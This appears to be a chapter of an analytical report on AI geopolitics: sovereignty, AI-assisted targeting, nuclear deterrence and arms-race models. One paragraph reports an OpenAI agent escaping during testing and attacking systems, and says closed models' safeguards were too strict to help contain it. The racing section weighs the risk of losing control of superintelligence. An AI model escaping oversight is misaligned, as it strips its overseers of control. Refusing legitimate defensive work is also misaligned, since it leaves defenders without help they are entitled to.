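Controls of this kind may not last. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, but failed because free encryption software spread around the world. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) describes two differences from that case. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls, so it can refuse a customer, and anyone who stole a frontier model would usually still need a data centre to run it. But open-weight models keep improving, and restrictions make less sense once foreigners can download something nearly as good.

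### AI targeting in the Iran war

In the 2026 war on Iran, American planners used the Maven Smart System, which combined Palantir's data software with Anthropic's Claude. Späth reports that Maven helped them select over 1,000 targets within 24 hours and that the opening attack was twice as large as the one on Iraq in 2003. American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days. In an earlier test, 20 people using Maven worked as fast as the 2,000-person targeting team of the Iraq war.

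These figures show how quickly the Americans chose targets, but not how much AI contributed to the result. The United States also had enough aircraft and missiles to hit that many targets, and in 2003 it had defeated Iraq's army within weeks using the larger team. A country with Maven but few bombers would have gained much less.

Faster targeting may also cause more mistakes. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so outsiders cannot settle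 the dispute.

Countries without frontier AI have also used AI in war. Späth reports that Israel's targeting software could produce around 100 targets a day in Gaza, compared with 50 a year before the army had it. Ukraine has more than 200 companies involved in making AI-powered drones. Some of these drones can lock onto a target and finish an attack after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. The AI runs on the drone itself, so a foreign government cannot turn it off remotely. But Ukraine depends on the American company Palantir for software that combines its satellite images, drone video and other intelligence.

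Iran's bigger problem was facing two much stronger air forces without a nuclear deterrent. AI probably made the bombing faster, and that speed might decide a future war between more equal armies. But Iran's case is weak evidence that a state needs its own frontier AI laboratory to defend itself.

### Weaknesses in encryption

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the American government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages, bank transfers and military orders. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States, had asked them to pause the research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement later, on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said that they had restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses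 posed no immediate threat to the public.

Governments around the world use many of the same encryption methods. If the NSA learns of a serious weakness first, the United States can repair its own systems and read other countries' messages until they repair theirs. A government may not know that its messages are being read, whereas a company that loses access to Fable knows it has.

Governments have used exported technology to spy on its buyers before, without AI. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred countries. They rigged some of the machines so that they could read the messages. Argentina used Crypto AG machines during the Falklands war without knowing that the Americans could follow its communications.

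This loss could become the most serious, because a government that knows what another will concede in a negotiation has little need to threaten it. But it is also the least certain so far. Nobody has shown that the United States has used the new findings against anyone, and the public does not know how practical an attack would be.

The advantage might also be short-lived. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Chinese researchers found the same weaknesses, the United States would have a strong reason to help everyone move to better encryption. But replacing old equipment takes years, and an agency that has recorded encrypted messages can still read them after the sender switches to a different encryption method.

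### What middle powers can do

A middle power is a state with substantial resources and influence that is neither the United States nor China. Its most ambitious option is to build its own AI systems. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe the costs of independent control as enormous. A country needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and a shortage of any one can hold up the rest. A rival can also attack these supplies. Keeping a data centre at home does not make it safe, since Iran has used drones against data centres.

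Japan's spending on chips shows how much just one part of competing in AI can cost. In April 2026 Japan added 4 billion dollars to its funding for Rapidus, a company trying to make advanced chips, bringing public investment to over 16 billion dollars. Even if Rapidus succeeds, Japan will still need machines from ASML and a competitive AI model.

Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, is more hopeful about countries building their own AI. Silicon Valley grew partly on Cold War military contracts, and rising defence budgets could do something similar for AI companies in South Korea, Israel or Ukraine, though Bego admits that this is speculative. The spending could also leave each country or region with its own expensive systems that do not work with anyone else's.

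Relying on a patron is cheaper. Britain got to test Mythos in April because it had both a close relationship with Washington and an institute that could do useful tests. The institute is much cheaper than a frontier laboratory. The United Arab Emirates is going further by planning a huge data centre campus to host American cloud companies. But the June order made no exception for British citizens, and under the November rule an Emirati data centre with American chips may need Washington's permission before it takes on a large Chinese customer.

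Countries that pool resources share the cost and have more bargaining power than each would alone. The EU has committed 20 billion euros to large AI data centres and wants to at least triple its capacity within five to seven years. But American cloud companies spent over 300 billion dollars on infrastructure in 2025 alone, according to Bego. The EU has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with roughly 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, and it has repeatedly delayed the bidding for the new centres. Pooling is more promising for things countries can easily share, such as ENISA's testing of Mythos 5 on behalf of the EU's 27 members.

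Once a government has downloaded an open-weight model onto its own computers, neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off. Even an American company, Hugging Face, used an open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, in July 2026 to contain an attack by an OpenAI agent that had escaped during testing, because the safeguards on American closed models were too strict for the job, according to The Standard's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*.

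Downloaded models are a weaker hedge in cybersecurity, where countries may need one most. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at attacking computer networks, and a model that is poor at finding security holes is less help in closing them. A downloaded model also becomes outdated, and nobody has promised a replacement. In July, China was considering restricting foreign access to its models, and the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. In November, the Trump administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose whether they used Chinese AI, according to ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026).

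The November chip rule could also weaken the hedge. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so if Moonshot releases a new model every year instead of every six months, countries that rely on these models will fall further behind the American frontier.

Concentrating on adoption means getting more out of AI that already exists. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report that the national security leaders they interviewed often considered adoption the decisive factor. The paper comes from OpenAI, which sells AI to governments, but the finding is consistent with Ding's history of general-purpose technologies. A hospital that has reorganised its work around last year's model may gain more than one that has bought this year's model and hardly uses it. But adoption can also deepen dependence, because the more a country's hospitals and tax offices use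 a foreign service, the more harm losing it would do.

### How much control is enough

Späth concludes that full control of AI is unrealistic for almost every state. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes an estimated 92 per cent of the most advanced chips, using ASML's machines, and perhaps fewer than a thousand people in the world can build and improve frontier models. No state outside the United States and China can secure all the chips, machines and expertise it needs, however much it spends, so governments should choose which kinds of dependence to accept. Späth's evidence suggests that even the United States lacks full control, since it needs Taiwanese chips, Dutch machines and Chinese rare earths.

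*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School, 2026) argues that countries can be secure without controlling the whole AI supply chain. Most parts of the chain have some alternative, so governments should identify the dangerous dependencies and address those. Vietnam, for example, combines a strong national technology company with research on Vietnamese-language models and foreign partnerships. When governments buy AI, they can favour systems that build domestic skills or let them change supplier.

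The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Späth asks whether a country can control every part of the chain, while the Bennett School asks whether it could cope if a supplier cut it off. The second question matters more for strategic autonomy, since a country can rely on imports, as Germany does for coffee, without losing control of its policies.

The Bennett School is probably too optimistic about chips, because replacing TSMC or ASML would take many years. But a chip embargo gives a government some time to respond, since chips already in the country keep working, whereas access to a foreign cloud service can end the same day. For most middle powers, the cheapest protection is therefore to keep enough computing power at home to run essential services on open-weight models, which would not require them to train frontier models.

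### Depending on AI and depending on a nuclear umbrella

A country that relies on foreign AI uses it every working day, whereas one under a nuclear umbrella may go decades without finding out whether its protector would keep its promise. An AI supplier can interrupt access during a trade dispute or, as in June, over safeguard concerns unrelated to the country that depends on it.

A threat to withhold AI chips or models is smaller than a nuclear threat and therefore easier to believe. Nobody would believe a nuclear threat over a tariff. Threatening to withhold AI risks far less, and the supplier can start with one model or one company and add more later. The second step of the argument, that the leading states can threaten the others, is therefore more convincing for AI than for nuclear weapons when the demand is modest. The Netherlands, for example, did change its export policy. The step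 is much less convincing when the demand is that a country give up territory or replace its government, since most governments would accept worse software to avoid that.

Cutting customers off also hurts suppliers. Nvidia and Anthropic want foreign sales, and each interruption gives buyers a reason to find other suppliers. The United States earns little directly from its nuclear umbrella, so American companies would not lose customers in the same way if Washington withdrew it.

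A country can reduce its dependence on foreign AI gradually. It might move its tax records to its own computers this year and its hospitals next year, becoming a little safer with each step, and it can stop when the next step costs more than it is worth. A nuclear weapons programme is most dangerous for a country when it is half-finished, because it can provoke an air strike, as Iran's did. Building AI capacity at home does not normally carry that risk.

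On the evidence so far, states without frontier AI face disadvantages that their governments can weigh against other goals, so competition "forces" them only in the weakest of the three meanings. The disadvantages would be much greater if the best models became far better than anything a country could download, or if the owners of those models could use them to disable the country's defences.

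## Whether AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent

North Korea is years behind in AI but still very dangerous to invade, because some of its nuclear weapons would probably survive an attack. Unless AI can change that, a nuclear state that falls behind in AI keeps its protection against conquest and can weigh AI against its other priorities. If AI can change it, even Russia would have to keep up. In an interview with Rodriguez about their *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said that a state whose AI undermined deterrence could gain an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate others.

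An attacker could cancel a deterrent by destroying or disabling nearly all of the enemy's weapons before the enemy fires them, by shooting down nearly everything it fires, or by combining the two.

### The case that it could

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the boldest case that AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent. Its main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years in AI could be as decisive. He argues that better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would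 sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

The Gulf War is an awkward example, though. Coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, but the US Air Force's postwar survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Pilots had trouble telling launchers from decoys and ordinary lorries. Sensors have improved enormously since then, but the launchers were the Iraqi weapons that most resembled a nuclear deterrent, and the coalition failed against them even as it crushed the army it could see.

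Aschenbrenner cites Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel as an example of missile defence. Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 drones and missiles. If these had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1 per cent would have meant about three nuclear explosions. In October 2024, Iran fired nearly 200 ballistic missiles at Israel, and around thirty hit one air base.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, are more careful in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They say a state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without disabling their nuclear weapons, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with a sudden cyberattack. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also disarm them. They suggest that AI might expose submarines by making the ocean "transparent", pinpoint mobile launchers, or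 make a near-perfect missile defence possible. But they acknowledge that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield President Reagan proposed in 1983, never came close to working despite heavy spending.

Subnuclear dominance would be alarming enough for Japan or Brazil, but much less so for Russia or China, which could answer a crippling attack with nuclear weapons. Only a strategic monopoly would put nuclear states in the same position as states without nuclear weapons.

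An attacker might also stop anyone from ordering a launch, without attacking the missiles themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that autonomous weapons could disable command systems very quickly. Pimpale points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that if such an attack worked, a war between great powers could begin and end within hours.

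### Why hiding is easier than finding

James Fearon, in the chapter for Kreps and colleagues that compares nuclear crises to auctions, doubts that even superintelligence could reliably carry out a disarming strike. The attacker has to find submarines, lorries, aircraft and buried stores, and hit all of them at about the same time. Success depends on thousands of machines and people working as planned on the first attempt. Nobody can rehearse the attack on the real target, so a superintelligent planner would have no good way to check its estimate of the odds. An AI that runs a national air traffic system can learn from millions of flights, but there is no such record of disarming strikes.

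The defender also has cheap ways to make the task harder. Decoys give an attacker more things to find and identify. A commander can choose a submarine's route or a launcher's next position by tossing a coin, and no amount of intelligence will predict the result. Fearon also mentions a colleague's suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China would put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies.

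A state can protect its command systems from cyberattack by isolating them from outside networks (air-gapping). Some orders still have to travel by radio, and Fearon suggests protecting these with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. The weaknesses in cryptography that American AI companies reported in 2026 make the printed tables more attractive, because the security of a random code that each side uses only once does not depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. Disabling an enemy's communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the enemy's weapons or overthrow its government before it restored communications.

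Fearon thinks missile defence is even harder. Some missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and each can travel with decoys. If a state still doubted that its missiles would get through, it could use other delivery systems, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo designed to cross an ocean on its own.

To track hidden weapons, a computer has to combine readings from many different sensors into one picture, which is called sensor fusion. Fearon reports that Edward Geist of RAND, author of *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), thinks this may be too hard for any computer, including a quantum one, when there are many objects and the information is poor. In a review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) adds that armed forces still avoid detection by moving, using complex terrain and giving ambiguous signals, despite great advances in surveillance. Geist also expects AI to help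 the side that is hiding, through "fog-of-war machines" that would flood the enemy's sensors with convincing false information.

A computer science result showing that a problem is intractable should not reassure a defender much by itself. It usually means that no method solves every case quickly, but a good program may still handle most cases that arise in practice. Chess on an arbitrarily large board is intractable in this sense, yet computers have beaten the best human players for decades. The defender's protection comes from the attacker's need for an almost perfect answer, because a very good one would still leave a few missiles intact.

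The likeliest result may be that AI speeds up the old contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, which calls this the hider-finder competition, AI will probably speed up both sides. Underwater drones, for example, could imitate the sound of a missile submarine and draw its pursuers away. Any lead might be brief and hard for either side to measure.

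Some people reject listing countermeasures at all. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm them may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon reasonably replies that if superintelligence can do anything physics allows, nobody can plan against it and nuclear weapons are useless, but racing to build it also makes little sense, because no government, including one's own, could be trusted with such power.

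### A hundred launchers

Even an attack that is very likely to destroy any given launcher may leave some intact. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and the attacker destroys each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the probability for each launcher rises to 0.999, the chance of destroying all 100 rises to about 90 per cent.

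| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

A 90 per cent chance of destroying an entire arsenal still leaves one chance in ten that something survives, and a single American missile submarine carries up to 20 missiles with several warheads each. Few gains would justify that risk. But missile defence, even if imperfect, would reduce how reliable the strike has to be. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the defence stops nine out of ten, an attacker who destroys each launcher with probability 0.99 has the same 90 per cent chance of escaping retaliation as one who has no defence but destroys each launcher with probability 0.999.

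Assuming that launchers are lost independently can understate or overstate the danger to the defender. It can understate the danger because launchers often share weaknesses. Suppose an attack relies on one flaw in the software of every launcher, and disables all of them 99 per cent of the time and none of them otherwise. Each launcher still has a 99 per cent chance of being lost, but the chance of losing them all is also 99 per cent, not the 37 per cent calculated by assuming independence. A defender should therefore want several kinds of weapon that have little in common, which is one reason the United States and Russia keep land-based missiles, submarines and bombers.

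The same assumption can make an attack look safer than it is. The first explosions may warn the remaining crews, who then move or fire. The attacker's planners may also be wrong about every launcher at once, perhaps because one type of decoy fooled all their sensors. If they estimate a 0.999 chance of destroying each launcher, but there is one chance in ten that the true figure is 0.9, the chance of destroying every launcher falls from 90 to 81 per cent. If the true figure is 0.9, about ten launchers survive.

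Small arsenals are the most exposed. Britain normally has one missile submarine at sea, so an enemy that could find it and strike the others in port would be close to eliminating Britain's deterrent. Exposure also depends on who the enemy is. Britain's main worry is Russia, which has no frontier AI, and Britain is allied to the United States, which leads in AI. North Korea, however, faces the United States, and India faces China. If AI begins to threaten deterrents, North Korea's would probably be among the first affected, and North Korea has almost no chance of matching American AI.

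### Whether defenders would have time

Fearon's countermeasures work only if a state adopts them before the attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nuclear forces change very slowly. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI greatly sped up science, an adversary might find new ways to defeat these submarines before the navy could modify them.

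This is the best reply to Fearon, but attackers have to build equipment too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) explains that tracking submarines would require a huge number of sensors, and that underwater drones are small, have limited power and communicate poorly through water. Even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would be difficult to follow all the time. On land, an attacker who finds a mobile launcher still has to hit it before it moves. AI can help with the search, but the attacker would also need better batteries, smaller electronics and faster weapons.

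Defenders can move launchers more often, put more submarines to sea and issue new codes within days or weeks, much less time than it takes to build a submarine. Speed favours the attacker most in cyberattacks, where a new AI model might find a flaw overnight that a navy needs months to repair. A nuclear state with weak AI therefore has good reason to test and isolate its command systems. It needs skilled engineers and perhaps access to a good model to do this, but it does not obviously need to build the best model in the world.

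### What frightened governments might do

Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch nuclear weapons in a crisis. If Moscow thought that Washington could destroy its missiles, it might want to fire them before it lost them. Knowing this, Washington would have a reason to strike first. Fearon thinks a war is more likely to start from such mutual fear than from a calm decision to disarm a rival.

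Another response is to build more weapons. In the table, a state with 100 launchers that adds another 200 cuts the chance of losing them all from 37 per cent to 5, provided the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher stays at 0.99. If that chance is 0.9999, the extra launchers hardly help. China is on course to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, more than twice as many as now, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. AI does not explain most of this growth. Satellite images showed China building hundreds of missile silos in 2021, before AI was prominent in nuclear debates, and American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons gave Beijing enough reason to want a larger force. Fear of AI could still make the build-up harder to stop.

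The closest thing to a precedent is Russia's response to American missile defence. After the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, Russia developed several weapons meant to get around them, including the Poseidon torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, rather than trying to build a matching defence. Russia was under pressure to spend on its nuclear forces, but it could choose to compete in a field where it was already strong. A nuclear state that falls behind in AI could make a similar choice. Some strategists also suggest sabotaging the rival's AI projects, which would carry its own dangers.

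A third possibility is to automate the decision to launch, so that killing the leadership does not prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that once someone had switched it on, the system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who made the final decision. In a 2022 statement, North Korea went further, saying that an attack endangering its nuclear command would bring a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", as the Modern War Institute reports. This could mean that a machine would launch the strike, or just that officers have standing orders to do so.

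Horowitz expects the states least sure of their ability to retaliate, such as North Korea and possibly Pakistan, to be the most tempted to automate their nuclear forces. The United States, Britain, France and China have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, while Russia has made no such pledge. The Arms Control Association criticises the lack of agreed definitions or rules for putting human control into practice.

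The danger was clear in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that was not taking place. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a malfunction and reported it as one. A fully automatic system would have had no one to make that judgement. Modern AI would add a further problem, because developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks. Horowitz notes, however, that generals and political leaders dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons, which is a strong reason to doubt that many states will do so.

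### Whether people believe an automated threat

The British survey experiment about a Russian invasion of Estonia suggested that automation could also help a state make threats, but the results were mixed across the three times Schwartz and Horowitz ran it.

All three studies set the invasion in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European members of NATO if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically when it detects a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the order is real.

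| Who took part | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did it make people less willing to fight? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Not clearly |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No, about 39% in both versions | Yes, by about 9 points |

The preprint *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports that about 400 people received each version in the first study. The share who strongly opposed military action rose from 10.9 per cent to 20 per cent when the threat was automated. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported fighting, depending on the version. People also thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely with the automatic system.

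The text of the first study included an explicit statement that a computer, and not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this statement from the second study because it might have exaggerated the effect. The public still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to fight was no longer statistically significant.

Members of parliament were less willing to fight when the threat was automated, even though they did not think Russia was any more likely to use a nuclear weapon. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Each politician also read both versions, in random order, while members of the public read only one. Reading both could have encouraged some politicians to give different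 answers. The sample of 117 people was also small.

The experiments therefore give fairly good evidence that automation makes threats more believable to the public, and weaker evidence that it would change what a government does. Participants were also told that the system was definitely on. A real government would have to convince its enemy of this, and the enemy would know that a bluff is cheaper and safer than a machine that might start a nuclear war by mistake. Still, automation is an option for a state that is behind in AI, since the Soviet Union built Perimeter with 1980s computers.

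### What would change the picture

On the present evidence, a large and varied nuclear force will probably keep protecting its owner even against a rival with much better AI. A small force that relies on one type of weapon is less safe. Aschenbrenner's case would be stronger if a navy showed in exercises that it could follow another country's missile submarines for months, or if a missile defence stopped nearly all of a large attack that included realistic decoys, at a lower cost per interception than the attacker paid per missile. Horowitz would also worry more if batteries, undersea communications and strike weapons improved faster than most experts expect. It would also matter if AI cut the time from designing a weapon to fielding it from a decade to a few months, because defenders would have much less time to respond.

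Fearon and Geist's argument would gain support if mobile launchers kept escaping in wars where the attacker had excellent AI and control of the air, or if decoys kept fooling the best tracking systems in realistic trials. It would also gain support if the strongest AI models repeatedly failed to break into isolated command systems in tests run by the systems' owners.

Much of this evidence would be secret. A country that learned to track its enemy's submarines would have strong reasons to hide it, so the lack of public proof is only mildly reassuring. Navies' purchases are harder to conceal. The United States, which has some of the best information on whether submarines can still hide, is building missile submarines that it expects to use for most of this century.

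## When racing is the best reply, and whether the United States and China are racing

A nuclear force that would survive a first strike protects its owner from conquest, but it does not stop a rival from building better AI. According to the fourth step of the argument, each state must acquire the technology, and its rivals respond by doing the same. Since the end of the First World War, theorists have been trying to work out when matching a rival is a government's best choice and when it is a damaging mistake.

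### How a build-up settles or runs away

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who had worked with an ambulance unit during the war, described an arms race in 1919 with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here x and y are the two states' stocks of arms, and dx/dt is how fast the first state is adding to its own. It adds more when its rival is heavily armed (k is how strongly it reacts) and less when its own forces are already a burden (a). It also adds a fixed amount (g) out of grievance or ambition, whatever its rival does.

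Suppose k = 0.5, a = 1 and g = 1, and neither state has any arms. Each starts building at a rate of 1. When both have one unit, the rate has dropped to 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5, and when both have two units, it is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so they stop. If they had started with four units each, the rate would have been −1, and they would have disarmed until they had two each.

If k is 1.5 instead, the build-up never levels off. Both states build at a rate of 2 when they have two units each, and at a rate of 6 when they have ten each. Whenever k is larger than a, fear of the rival grows faster than the burden of keeping up, so each round of building leads to a bigger one.

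Goodwill can sometimes prevent this. If k is still 1.5 but g is −1, two states that start with one unit each will disarm, but if they start with three units each, they will race without limit. An early agreement may therefore work where a later one would fail.

As Fearon pointed out in *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), states in these equations react automatically instead of making decisions, and they never use their weapons. In Fearon's own model, each state chooses in every round whether to build another unit and whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. Two equal rivals stop building once neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none.

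If an attacker needs three times as many arms as the defender to win, the rivals stop at one unit each, because a second unit would give only a two-to-one advantage. They stop at three units each if the attacker needs 1.5 times as many, and at eleven each if it needs 1.1 times as many. If any advantage is enough to win, they never stop. They may instead fight at the outset if the build-up would cost more than it is worth.

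An attacker would need an enormous advantage over a state with a large nuclear arsenal, and in Fearon's model rivals can then stop arming early. People who think a small lead in superintelligence would be decisive are in effect assuming that m is close to 1, which is why they expect an endless race. Secrecy makes stopping harder, because the more a state can build before its rival notices, the more arms both need before they feel safe. AI companies often keep their best models in-house for months.

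### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two simple games show when racing is a state's best choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In the stag hunt, racing is best only if the other side races. It is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. The table shows how much a state values each outcome in the two games.

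| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains one point more by racing whether or not its rival races, so a promise to hold back is worthless unless someone can punish cheating. In the stag hunt, the best outcome is for both states to hold back, so a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat.

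How much trust a state needs depends on what would happen if it held back alone. With the numbers in the table, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If holding back alone were worth −7 instead of 1, it would need to be more than 90 per cent sure. In that case, two governments that both want to stop might still race because each is only 80 per cent sure of the other. Better information could stop that race, but it would not stop a race in the prisoner's dilemma.

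Only the prisoner's dilemma fits the claim that states must race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that competition over superintelligence is closer to a stag hunt, because a race could end in a great-power war or in humans losing control of AI, and both sides would rather avoid those outcomes than win.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two states that expect to play many times may cooperate, since a state that cheats loses the other's cooperation in later rounds. Theorists have used this idea to explain arms control. Fearon objects that it leaves out the accumulation of arms and the option of attacking. The objection is especially serious if the winner of an AI race could dominate its rivals for good, because they would have no later round in which to punish it.

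### When a catastrophe is worse than losing

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed the first such model for AI in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. A team's speed depends on its skill and on how many safety precautions it chooses to take, since precautions slow it down. The fastest team wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Adding teams, or making them more hostile, can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so does information about the teams' skill levels, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly how much safety it has to give up to get ahead.

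In that model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, so a team that hates its rivals has little to lose by taking risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause and make it safe. The outcome depends on four quantities.

- **The capability gap (Δ)** is how far the leader is ahead. At zero, the two states are level.
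- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W.
- **The cost of losing control (C)** is how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with how good a safe win would be. Both states lose C, whoever caused the catastrophe.
- **Uncertainty (σ)** is how hard it is to predict the winner. When it is low, even a small lead makes victory very likely.

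Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a state that wins after pausing has none. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Another team could have read the same surveys and chosen 5 or 25 per cent.

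If the rival pauses, a state should pause too once

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^−B) × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and B, which equals 0.15 ÷ σ, is the boost from racing. If the rival races, the state should pause only once

C ≥ (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

For two bitter rivals who are exactly level (W = 1 and q = 0.5), with σ = 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. The payoffs at three values of C illustrate these thresholds.

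| Outcome for one state | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Both race, even though both would prefer a joint pause. When C is 5, they are in a stag hunt, called Trust, and each should do what it expects the other to do. When C is 10, in the world called Safe Harmony, each should pause whatever the other does. The second threshold is so high because a state that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent, since its rival will probably win and is still racing.

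In the fourth world, Subversion, one state is well ahead. If the leader has a 95 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, it should pause however little harm a catastrophe would do, because it hardly needs the extra speed. The laggard should still race unless C is above 3.9, since it has a better chance of winning if the leader pauses.

In this model, a government has to race only if it thinks losing is nearly as bad as a catastrophe. With W = 1, a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. If C is below 1.6, the drop from losing to catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the drop from winning to losing. Few people would say human extinction is so little worse than losing. If losing is only half as bad (W = 0.5), the thresholds fall to 0.3 and 3.9. Doubling the uncertainty while keeping W at 1 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

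Racing can also become compulsory if a government thinks the risk is low. This is partly hidden in the model, where a state can only go faster by taking more risk. A government sceptical of the danger might think that racing brings the same boost with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. With that figure, the first threshold rises from 1.6 to about 38. The disagreement about whether to race is therefore largely about how likely AI is to escape human control, and experts' views on that differ widely.

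The model also assumes that a state which pauses will eventually build a perfectly safe superintelligence, which favours pausing. In the model, the race happens once and ends when somebody wins. Roussel and colleagues expect that more than two competitors would leave less room for a stable pause.

They argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite opinion polls, the open letters of 2023 and that year's Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries warned of catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Most of this evidence predates Donald Trump's return to office. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

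### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

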